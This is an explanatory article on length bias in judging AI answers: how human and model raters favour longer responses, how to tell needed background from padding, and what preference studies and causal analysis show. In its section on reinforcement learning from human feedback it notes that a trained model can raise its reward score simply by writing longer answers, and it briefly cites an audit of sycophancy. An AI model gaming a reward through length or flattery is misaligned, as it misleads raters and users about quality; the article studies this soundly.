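# Length bias in judging how much background an answer needs

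## What needed background is, and why length obscures it

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer of two answers from an AI language model just because it is longer. The judge may be a person or another language model. Developers train their models on large numbers of these comparisons, so whatever influences the judges also affects the answers users receive. Judges often choose the longer answer, and this observed tendency, whatever its cause, is called the length preference. Length bias is only the part of that preference that would remain if the added text were useless to the reader.

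An answer to a technical question often has to include background, such as definitions, context or assumptions, so that a reader can understand the main point. Background is needed if a given reader would misunderstand the answer, or be unable to use it, without that background. Padding is text that helps no plausible reader, such as restatement, stock caveats and preamble. Needed background and padding are hard to tell apart because both make an answer longer. Plenty of text is also neither padding nor needed by the person asking. A definition of "standard deviation" may be essential to one reader and unnecessary for another. Giving it to the second reader is over-explaining, but the definition is not padding, because it would still help the first.

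### One question, three answers

Suppose that a nurse and a biostatistician each ask an AI model what a hazard ratio of 0.8 in a clinical trial means. The trial compared a treatment with a control and recorded how long each patient went before some event, such as a relapse or death. Answer S, at 25 words, gives the interpretation and stops:

> In this trial, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means events occurred at a 20% lower rate in the treatment group than in the control group.

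Answer B, at 90 words, adds a definition of hazard and one assumption:

> In this trial, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means events occurred at a 20% lower rate in the treatment group than in the control group. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among patients who have not yet had it. It is not the share of patients who have the event by the end of the trial, so 0.8 does not mean 20% fewer patients had it. Using a single figure also assumes that the ratio between the groups stayed the same throughout the trial.

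Answer P has 90 words too, but the extra 65 are padding:

> In this trial, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means events occurred at a 20% lower rate in the treatment group than in the control group. In other words, the event rate in the treatment group was 0.8 times the rate in the control group, which is a reduction of one fifth. It is important to note that every trial has limitations and that readers should interpret results with care. Individual patients may respond differently. Anyone with questions about a particular treatment should consult a qualified health professional before making decisions.

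The additions in B follow the standard definitions, which Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) set out for medical researchers in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*. If T is the time at which a patient has the event, the hazard at time t is approximately P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ for a small interval Δ. This is the proportion of patients still at risk who will have the event in the next short interval, divided by the interval's length. The hazard ratio is the treatment group's hazard divided by the control group's. Reporting one hazard ratio for a whole trial relies on the proportional hazards assumption, which is that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up.

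### Testing for need by removal

We can test whether the nurse needs the longer of S and B by removing the passage and checking whether the nurse still understands the answer and can act on it. This is more direct than a judge's verdict on the two answers, which will not settle the question, and it requires no ratings. Readers can't unread a definition, so in practice the test needs two groups of similar readers, one with the passage and one without, who attempt the same task.

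The nurse might need to tell a patient what the result means for people like them. A well-known mistake is to read the hazard ratio as a risk ratio, which compares how many patients have the event by a certain date. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) point out in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that people often do this. In their example, the hazard ratio is 0.5 at every time point, but the risk ratio after five years is about 0.53. They note that the gap grows with longer follow-up or more events.

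The same arithmetic applies to 0.8. If the ratio is constant, the share of treated patients still free of the event equals the control group's share raised to the power 0.8. That gives the following figures per 100 patients:

| Control patients with the event | Treated patients, if 0.8 were a risk ratio | Treated patients, if 0.8 is a constant hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 40 | 42.6 |
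| 90 | 72 | 84.2 |

A nurse who has only S, and who takes "20% lower rate" to mean 20% fewer patients, is almost exactly right when the event is rare but badly wrong when it is common. In the last row, the nurse would think the treatment spares 18 patients per 100 when it spares 6. The definition in B should stop the nurse from quoting the wrong figure, though it doesn't let them work out the correct one. It should also prompt them to look for the trial's survival figures, which Dumas and Stensrud regard as closer to plain-language notions of a treatment effect. So the same nurse, with the same question, needs the definition if the trial has many events but can almost do without it if there are few.

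The sentence about the assumption can also be needed. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* (2022) describes KEYNOTE-604, a trial of the drug pembrolizumab against placebo in small-cell lung cancer. The reported hazard ratio for disease progression or death was 0.75. With constant hazards, one group's median time to progression or death would be a third longer than the other's. The observed medians were 4.3 and 4.5 months, and the two groups' curves were intertwined for the first four months, so the assumption failed. Anyone who told a patient, based on the 0.75 alone, to expect a steady benefit from the first week would have misled them.

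The biostatistician doesn't need the additions in B, because they already know what a hazard is and that a single ratio presupposes proportionality. Any other background they need depends on how they plan to use the number. Bartlett and colleagues construct a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an unmeasured risk factor and the treatment halves the hazard in carriers and non-carriers alike. Carriers die sooner, and they die faster in the control group, so by time 5 they make up 27% of the surviving treated patients but only 12% of the surviving controls. Those shares give an overall hazard ratio of about 0.70 at that time, although the ratio is still 0.5 among carriers and among non-carriers.

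For related reasons, Dumas and Stensrud warn against comparing a hazard ratio from an analysis that adjusted for patients' characteristics with one from an analysis that did not. A biostatistician who plans to compare the 0.8 with another trial's figure therefore needs to know which variables the analysis adjusted for. None of the three answers includes this information. A biostatistician who only wants to check a sentence in a press release doesn't need it, and S is enough.

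Asking readers whether the answer was clear can mislead the tester. A nurse who has misread S does not know it, and might well give S full marks. A nurse who has read P may feel better informed than one who has read S, despite having learned nothing more. The removal test avoids both problems, but its result holds only for the task the tester chose. It can also go wrong when two passages serve the same purpose, since a reader copes with the loss of either and both then look unnecessary. The tester therefore has to remove them together as well as separately. The test is also slow, which is presumably why developers collect choices instead.

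### When background gets in the way

Research on teaching suggests that surplus background can hinder a knowledgeable reader, such as a biostatistician, as well as take up a few seconds of their time. Educational psychologists use the term expertise reversal effect for cases in which guidance that helps novices stops helping more knowledgeable learners, or hinders them. Kalyuga (2007), in the review *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect through working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. An explanation organises the material for novices, who have no stored knowledge to do this, but experts must work to match it against what they already know. "Expertise" in this literature means familiarity with a narrow kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

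The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018) describes a set of experiments that came close to the choice between S and B. Oksa and colleagues gave readers extracts from Shakespeare, either in the original alone or with line-by-line explanations in modern English. Novices learned better with the explanations. Shakespeare experts learned better without them, and those who had them reported a higher mental load. The experts could not help checking each explanation against their own interpretation, which distracted them from the text.

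That is effectively a removal test, since it compares how well two kinds of reader understand the material with and without the same passages. Applying the result to hazard ratios requires some care, because line-by-line notes are hard to skip, whereas the extra sentences in B come after the interpretation and a biostatistician can stop reading there. Those sentences probably hinder a biostatistician only a little, but the effect would be larger if the definition came first or if every paragraph of a long answer included one.

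The effect is not always a full reversal. The Chartered College of Teaching notes that some techniques that help novices do not harm more knowledgeable learners, especially when the gap between the groups is modest. In one study it describes, university students kept a learning journal, some with written prompts. The prompts helped at first, but by the second half of the semester the students no longer needed them. The two groups learned equally well, and those with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* (2014) cites a milder case, in which a long verbal explanation of an equation gave advanced students no benefit because they could understand the equation by itself. The evidence of outright harm is also thinner in places than the effect's reputation suggests. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (2023), a literature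 review, concludes that duplicated content hinders learners with high prior knowledge, but it could draw on only four studies.

The need for background also varies within the general public. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared summaries of scientific work at different levels of complexity among lay readers with more and less familiarity with the topic. Readers who knew little did better with plain language. Those who knew more were better served by complex summaries, even ones containing the original scientific text, and tended to skip parts of the plain versions. However, the plain summaries often contained less information, so the more familiar readers may have been reacting to missing content rather than excess explanation. The paper recommends reserving the plainest language for audiences who know very little. "Nurse" and "biostatistician" are similarly rough labels, since a nurse who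 runs cancer trials may need no more than S.

### From a choice to a trained model

The background an answer needs therefore depends on the reader, the purpose and the question. The usual way of training a model on human judgements doesn't account for the reader or the purpose unless the question mentions them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this two-stage procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the form common at the time.

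The first stage starts from preference pairs. Each record consists of a prompt x, the answer that won and the answer that lost. From many such records, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, R(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

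If the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and S a score of 0.5, the predicted probability that a judge chooses B is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), which is roughly 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

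In the second stage the answering model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changes the answering model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) − λ · D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and λ sets how large the penalty for that movement is. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Apart from this penalty, training pushes the answering model only toward a higher score from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that this score rose strongly with length. When it does, the model can easily raise its score by writing longer answers.

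A preference record contains a choice between answers, but no reason for the choice and no description of the person who made it or the reader they had in mind. Sometimes there was no such person. Of the three datasets in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, only one holds labels from human annotators who compared answers. In another, the labels were assigned automatically from each answer's upvotes on a technical question site. In the third, a model wrote both answers, and the losing answer was the one it had written when instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

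The record doesn't show whether judges chose an answer because they needed its background or because it was longer. Suppose 100 judges each compare S with B. In one version, 70 are nurses who choose B because they need the definition, and 30 are biostatisticians who choose S because they don't. In another, all 100 are biostatisticians, but 70 choose B out of length bias, after glancing at the two answers and assuming the longer one is more thorough. Both versions produce 70 wins for B and 30 for S. In both, B's best-fitting score is therefore higher than S's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, and that margin applies to whoever asks the question next.

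## Do human raters prefer longer answers, and is that a mistake?

Vote counts alone can't separate length bias from a need for background, but researchers can learn more by changing which answer is longer and asking the same judges again. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practising lawyers, and their votes shifted heavily toward the longer document.

### Making the weaker document the longer one

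Yang and colleagues compared two ways of grading legal work. They took 30 tasks typical of large commercial law firms, such as outlining the best objection to a subpoena or telling a client what it may not do between the signing and closing of a merger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The task and source material stayed the same, and only a "quality profile" in the prompt changed, which set the level of six qualities, including completeness, precision and analytical depth. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, graded the documents. For some tasks, they compared the documents in pairs and could not call a tie.

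The lawyers picked the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. It is therefore nearly impossible to tell from these votes whether the lawyers preferred quality or length.

To pull quality and length apart, the researchers invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, with one change. The excellent document stayed as it was, but the model rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The target length was

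T = 2w_E − w_B

where w_E is the word count of the excellent document and w_B that of the original weaker one. If these were 1,500 and 1,000 words, the new version had to be about 2,000 words, so that it exceeded the excellent document by as much as it had previously fallen short. The researchers accepted the first complete draft that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent document. Otherwise they adjusted the requested word count and tried again. Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these pairs:

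| Excellent document against | Pairs | Its win rate before | Its win rate after | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

### Splitting the preference

Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference went with length by using a simple model. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed:

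p_before = 0.5 + Q + L

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

Here p is the excellent document's win rate, L is the part of its advantage associated with length, and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives

L = (p_before − p_after) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points

Q = (p_before + p_after) / 2 − 0.5 = 7.0 percentage points

Before adjusting for length, the excellent documents won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 points above chance. Under the model, they would have won 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long, so about 66% of their advantage is associated with length.

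These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the one for Q from 0.7 to 13.2. The share left for everything except length could be anywhere from 5.8% to 56.5%. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling the twelve lawyers and did not account for similarity between judgements on the same task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Q may also be small because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose quality levels that were close together. An AI judge picked the excellent document over the good one in only 69 of 100 trials.

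It is tempting to read L as length bias, and Yang and colleagues warn against this. The longer documents may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a document to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways. We can see how much this matters by adding a term d to the second equation, for any change in the weaker document's real merit:

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L − d

L then becomes (26.7 − d) / 2 points. It drops to about 8 if the rewritten documents improved enough to win an extra 10 points of the vote, rises to about 18 if they got worse by the same amount, and is zero if better content accounts for the whole swing. We can't determine d from the experiment.

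The prompt gives some reason to think that d was positive. Its standing instructions were to be concise, avoid filler and leave out generic disclaimers, and the rewriting step added only a word count. A model with those instructions probably filled at least some of the extra space with further legal points and explanations. If so, the difference between the documents the lawyers compared was more like the difference between S and B in the hazard-ratio example than the one between S and P.

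Other results from the same study suggest that much of the length was unnecessary. On other tasks, the lawyers scored each document against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Legal experts had written the rubrics in advance, and in a sample the researchers checked, most items tested completeness or another of the six qualities. When excellent documents were compared with intermediate ones half their length, the two earned equal points on 75.4% of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, while the excellent document earned more on 14.1% and fewer on 10.5%. Doubling the length therefore added little that the rubric writers had thought to ask for. This doesn't prove that the rest was padding, since a rubric can miss a good argument that nobody anticipated, and the scores are for the original documents, not the rewritten ones.

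### Longer, but not by how much

In the original comparisons, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant trend between the size of the length gap and how often lawyers preferred the higher-level document (p = 0.206). Such a trend might be expected if lawyers rewarded length as such. The higher-level document won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more), with a peak of 70.7% in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to the size of the difference.

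If so, a two-sentence definition could win an answer about as many votes as two pages of background. But the evidence for this is not strong. In the rewritten pairs, the win rate fell further against intermediate documents than against good ones, and the intermediate pairs typically had a larger length gap. The intervals overlap too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

The lawyers may also have preferred longer documents because they were rushing. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, which is not long for two legal documents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer one. But the lawyers chose the higher-level document in 70.8% of the slower half of evaluations, against 64.9% of the faster half. That document was nearly always the longer one, so they favoured length slightly more when they took more time,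 which does not fit well with a bias that comes only from skimming.

### Experts and crowd workers

If preferring longer answers were a beginner's mistake, experts would make it less often. Two studies from 2023 compared experts with crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and their findings on the effect of expertise seem at first to conflict.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law. These experts compared answers to questions from two Reddit forums and explained each choice in writing. The answers came from other users or from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers read 50 of these explanations and 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier OpenAI project, WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering. Completeness decided the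 choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers cared more about conciseness and specific details, and they preferred shorter answers even when these might be incomplete.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers and experts compare answers from the same set. GPT-4 had answered 40 general questions in twelve versions, some correct and some with deliberate factual or language errors, at either about 100 or about 50 words. Wu and Aji converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings. For both groups, the longer version had a higher rating than the matching shorter one in all six pairs, and the gap was wider for experts in five of the six. The average gap was about 154 points for experts and 93 for crowd workers. Under the standard Elo formula, these gaps predict that the longer version would win 71% and 63% of comparisons, respectively,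 counting a tie as half a win.

Wu and Aji say that experts showed the least length bias of all their judges, but they base this on a count of decisions by answer length, not on the Elo gaps. Experts also declared more ties, which may explain some of the discrepancy. When the researchers asked separately about helpfulness, experts preferred longer answers much more strongly than crowd workers did. For correct answers, the gap between long and short was 229 points among experts and 62 among crowd workers.

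The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues also checked how often a simple rule, "pick the longer answer", would have matched people's choices, and it matched the experts' more often:

| | Xu and colleagues | Wu and Aji |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Graduates judging questions in their own field | Holders of a master's degree judging general questions |
| Crowd workers | WebGPT raters, who judged different questions | Online workers in the United States, who judged the same questions |
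| Answer length | About 100 words on average in the expert set | About 50 or 100 words, by design |
| Longer answer favoured by experts | 68% | 71% (from Elo ratings) |
| Longer answer favoured by crowd workers | 52% to 57% | 63% (from Elo ratings) |

In both studies, experts leaned toward longer answers more than crowd workers did, but neither study isolates subject knowledge as the cause. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the two groups judged different questions and different systems' answers. The experts were also asked whether each answer covered every aspect of the question, which would itself prompt remarks about completeness. Their explanations averaged 174 words, compared with 46 for the crowd workers', so they had more room to mention completeness or anything else. Wu and Aji used the same questions for both groups, but chose ones that need no specialist knowledge. Their experts'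 main qualification was a strong command of English, and these experts judged only 200 comparisons, so the Elo ratings based on their judgments are rough.

The JudgmentBench data show the opposite pattern among lawyers with different amounts of experience:

| Years of practice | Chose the higher-level, usually longer, document |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% |
| 4 to 7 | 74.3% |
| 8 to 11 | 67.5% |
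| 12 to 15 | 68.6% |
| 16 to 19 | 63.7% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% |

The most experienced lawyers were close to indifferent. They may have given less credit for length, or the model's standard of excellence may have differed from theirs. They may also have found explanations of familiar law a nuisance, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. We can't tell from these figures which explanations are right, because quality and length rose together in the original documents. The groups were also small, with three lawyers in the first row and seven in the last.

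The experts here were of several kinds, and some were judging on behalf of other readers. A biology graduate who compares two answers on a forum for simple explanations already knows the biology, and probably prefers the fuller answer because they can see what a beginner would miss. In comments that Xu and colleagues collected, one expert preferred an answer with a clearer example "for people who may not have experience in biology". Another conceded that there was more to inflation than the chosen answer covered, but valued it for being concise and easy for someone without a background in economics. Both were guessing what another reader needed, and one guess favored more explanation while the other favored less. Stating who the reader is, which a later section examines, would replace some of this guesswork.

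### When the extra text is wrong

The crowd workers' least defensible choice in Wu and Aji's data was to rate 100-word answers with several major factual errors at 1025, above correct 50-word answers at 970. One answer with major errors, to a question about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts reversed the order, rating the long, wrong answers at 892 and the short, correct ones at 1029.

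The crowd workers preferred the longer answer even when the extra text was false advice, which is useless to a reader. That fits the definition of length bias, but it doesn't show why they chose the longer answer. They barely penalised factual errors in answers of any length, so some may have believed the false details and chosen the longer answer for its apparent content rather than for its length.

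### Confidence without understanding

Padding may leave readers feeling better informed than they are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* when they varied the length of AI explanations. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects or trivia.

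In the experiment on length, 179 people saw three kinds of explanation. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers spread the three kinds evenly across questions, so an explanation's length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

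Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it did not. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons.

The researchers then measured whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Reading a hundred words of reasoning made people more confident but didn't improve their judgment. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

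The additional text did not help participants decide whether to believe an answer, but it still affected their trust. This is good evidence of a bias in trust, though not of one in preference, since nobody in the experiment chose between two answers. The finding is also limited to readers who could not easily check the content. When participants overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A physicist reading one of the items, an explanation of colliding carts, might well have spotted a flaw that these readers missed.

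The long explanations in this study gave reasons rather than padding, and a reader might have learned some physics from them when the answer was correct, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test for that. Participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the model's default explanations when the researchers kept only the cases in which the opening phrase, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence.

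### Surplus words in a short instruction

We might expect people to mark down information they didn't need, especially if it slowed them. Psycholinguists have tested this on a very small scale. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which he called the maxim of quantity. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, tested the "no more" part with instructions such as "put the apple on the towel in the box", where "on the towel" identifies the right apple if there are two but is unnecessary if there is only one.

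Speakers included surplus descriptions of this kind about 30% of the time. A separate group of listeners rated instructions from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (could not be better). In the cleaner version of this experiment, instructions with a surplus phrase averaged about 4.3 and concise ones about 4.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a further experiment that tracked listeners' eyes found that the surplus phrase briefly misled them, a problem the ratings did not clearly reflect. When they heard "on the towel", they tended to look at an empty towel, as if the apple were supposed to go there.

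Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners ‘only moderately Gricean’?*, suspected the rating scale. If 3 means adequate, a listener may well give a 4 or 5 to anything that is more than adequate, including an instruction with too much in it. They repeated the rating experiment with 24 students and asked instead how natural each instruction sounded. This time the listeners did mark surplus information down:

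| Instruction | One possible object | Two possible objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without the identifying phrase | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| With the identifying phrase | 4.10 | 4.26 |

Leaving out a needed phrase lowered ratings more than adding an unneeded one, but both differences were significant. Engelhardt's group objected in *Are listeners ‘fully’ Gricean?* that Davies and Katsos had credited them with a stronger theoretical position than they intended. The results are fairly similar, since average ratings in the earlier study also tended to be lower when there were surplus phrases.

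It remains unclear whether people mark down surplus information because it slows them. Davies and Katsos found that ratings took no longer after a surplus phrase, averaging 1.89 seconds with it and 1.91 without. They started timing at the end of the instruction, when any confusion partway through might have passed. The eye-tracking experiment did detect such confusion, but the ratings came from other listeners, so these studies don't show that anyone penalised an extra phrase because it slowed them.

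A surplus phrase can even be useful. Engelhardt and colleagues cite earlier work by Deutsch and Pechmann, who argued that redundant descriptions helped listeners find an object faster. But all of these findings concern spoken phrases of three or four words, which a listener can't skip, so we shouldn't assume they apply to three paragraphs of background on a screen. The effect of how the rating question is worded is more likely to apply. Raters may judge the same surplus quite differently on a scale where 5 means "could not be better" than on one where 5 means "very natural", and they may be more forgiving still when asked to judge helpfulness or level of detail.

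### Preference, bias and need

The clearest evidence of length bias comes from Steyvers and colleagues' readers, who became more confident when given text that did not help them judge an answer, and from the crowd workers who rated long falsehoods above short truths. Even there, persuasive content may partly explain the results. The lawyers' reversal and the experts' liking for fuller answers show a preference for length, and a strong one in the lawyers' case, but they do not show that the preference was a mistake.

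None of these experiments measured the need for background. The over-description studies came closest to measuring need, because the researchers knew exactly what each listener required. The same phrase was necessary with two objects on the table and surplus with one, and raters in Davies and Katsos's study scored it lower when it was surplus. Researchers can't see what a reader needs from a legal memo or an explanation of a hazard ratio in the same way, so they would need the removal test. They could give the merger memo to clients with and without experience of mergers, leave out the explanatory passages for half of each group, and count how many of the restrictions each client overlooks.

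## What it means for length to confound the judgement

Longer answers can win votes for several reasons, only some of which make the votes mistaken. The extra background may help the reader, or length itself may sway the rater. Another factor, such as a more capable model, may also make answers both longer and better. Causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, show how these explanations differ.

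### Three causal diagrams

| Explanation | Diagram | Effect of padding on votes |
|---|---|---|
| The background is useful | background → better answer → vote; background → more words | None |
| Length sways the rater | background → more words → vote | Same as background of equal length |
| A common cause is at work | harder question or abler model → more words; harder question or abler model → better answer → vote | None |

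If the background is useful, length is a by-product, and a writer who could give the same explanation in fewer words would lose no votes. If length sways the rater, it is a mediator, a factor through which a cause has its effect. A common cause is a confounder, because it makes length and votes rise together even if neither affects the other. Strictly speaking, length itself isn't the confounder in any of these diagrams, but researchers often use the word loosely. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call length a confounder in some passages and a mediator in others. All three explanations can hold at once, and in most data they probably do.

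Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't by itself explain why the longer one wins, but a difference between the two writers can. For example, when Yang and colleagues prompted a model for excellent legal documents, it wrote documents that were both longer and better. The person voting can also be a common cause of an answer's length and the preference for it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and like them because of their professional interests. Their votes would be weak evidence of how a patient would judge the same answers.

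Researchers can test how much a common cause explains by holding the question and the model fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 models, with up to four models answering each opening prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the model and other features of the text. The association persisted later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model, but the figure was only 1.8 points.

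The pattern also appears when language models do the judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking, with the question and judge held constant and after controlling for which model wrote the answer.

Harder questions and more capable models are therefore only part of the explanation. It remains unclear how much of the rest is due to useful background and how much to length itself. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but this would happen whether the responses contained more information or only appeared to.

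### Total and direct effects

The total effect of adding background is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the background also makes the answer longer. The direct effect is the change when the answer's length stays fixed. In the hazard-ratio example, S is the 25-word interpretation, B is S plus 65 words of background, and P is S plus 65 words of padding. Comparing B with S gives the total effect, and comparing B with P gives the direct effect at 90 words.

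Suppose that B beats S in 70% of votes and P beats S in 60%. S would win 50% against an identical copy of itself, so

total effect of the background = 70 − 50 = 20 points

direct effect at 90 words = 70 − 60 = 10 points

effect of length through padding = 60 − 50 = 10 points

Half of B's advantage would then come from its extra words, whatever they contained. The split depends on the filler, because raters who find the padding in P irritating will mark it down, which makes the direct effect of the background look larger. It also depends on the length chosen. At 25 words, the definition of hazard would fit only if it replaced part of the interpretation, so the direct effect at that length could be negative even though adding the definition to a longer answer helps.

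*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports a case in which holding length fixed removed an effect of content. A model wrote descriptions of fictional patients, either with or without a structured account of the patient's psychology. When the researchers controlled for word count, the account kept 92% of its effect on ratings of the patient's maladaptive strategies and 94% of its effect on ratings of negative appraisals. But its effect on ratings of the patient's sense of threat collapsed when they compared descriptions of matched length. Their explanation is that the account led the model to describe the threat more fully, which made the text both longer and more vivid.

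A fuller description takes more words, so a comparison that allows no extra words also rules out most of that description. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that raters rewarded length in the threat ratings. Any adjustment for length has the same problem, including the regression by Dubois and colleagues that a later section examines. Adjusting can remove a bias, but it can also remove credit for content that needed the extra words.

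### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose raters compare B with S on many prompts, and the background in B is needed in half of them. In world 1, raters choose B 80% of the time when the background is needed and 50% of the time when it isn't. Overall, they choose it

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

of the time. In world 2, they choose B 65% of the time whether or not the background is needed, because they lean toward the longer answer. A developer who sees only the pooled votes sees 65% in both worlds, and more votes of the same kind won't help. But the right response is different in each. Correcting for length in world 1 would take the definition away from nurses who need it, while trusting the votes in world 2 would make answers longer for everyone.

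Two kinds of added data would tell the worlds apart:

| Comparison | World 1: votes follow need | World 2: votes follow length |
|---|---|---|
| B against S, all prompts | 65% | 65% |
| B against S, background needed | 80% | 65% |
| B against S, background not needed | 50% | 65% |
| B against P, all prompts | 65% | 50% |

Labeling each prompt by whether the rater needs the background splits the prompts into two groups. With 50 independent votes in each group, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of 9 or 10 points, so the 30-point gap of world 1 would usually stand out. Comparing B with P requires no labels. The two answers are equally long, so raters in world 2 split their votes evenly between them. Raters in world 1 still choose B when they need the background, provided they consider P and S equally good.

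The labels can't come from the votes. The removal test would supply them, but it is easier to mark in advance what an answer must contain. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, did this for 100 everyday decisions. Each scenario lists two or three critical items, which change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional items, which are accurate but safe to drop. For example, if someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, the warning about carbon monoxide is critical. One language model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and Cahyono reviewed them.

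Some of these labels will be wrong, which makes world 1 look more like world 2. If 80% of the labels in each group are right, raters in world 1 will choose B in 74% of the prompts labelled "needed" (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%) and in 56% of the others. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the researcher needs more votes to detect it.

Some data count against a pure world 2, in which the preference for length is the same everywhere. Chen and colleagues found that participants gave length less weight in their ratings if they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, and more if they had asked for longer ones. Participants also gave length more weight when the prompt was long. But past requests and prompt length are only rough signs of need, since someone who likes short answers may still need the carbon monoxide warning.

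*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, uses similar reasoning. Judges generally scored longer responses as more sycophantic, which could mean that length swayed them or that praising someone takes more words. But when users sought validation for their egos, the correlation reversed, and the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. A judge swayed by length alone would have scored longer responses higher there too. The paper concludes that settling the matter would require a study that fixes length by construction, as the comparison of B with P does.

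### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects votes mainly because longer answers contain more information. They assume that the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as annotator e sees it, has two parts that add up:

Q_e(z | x) ∝ D_e(z | x) + H_e(z | x)

D is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on things like consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is more varied and harder to predict from the instruction.

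They tested the idea on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human rater) compares two sets of answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 answered the instructions under various prompts, then judged those answers against its ordinary ones. A prompt that made no difference would therefore score 50%.

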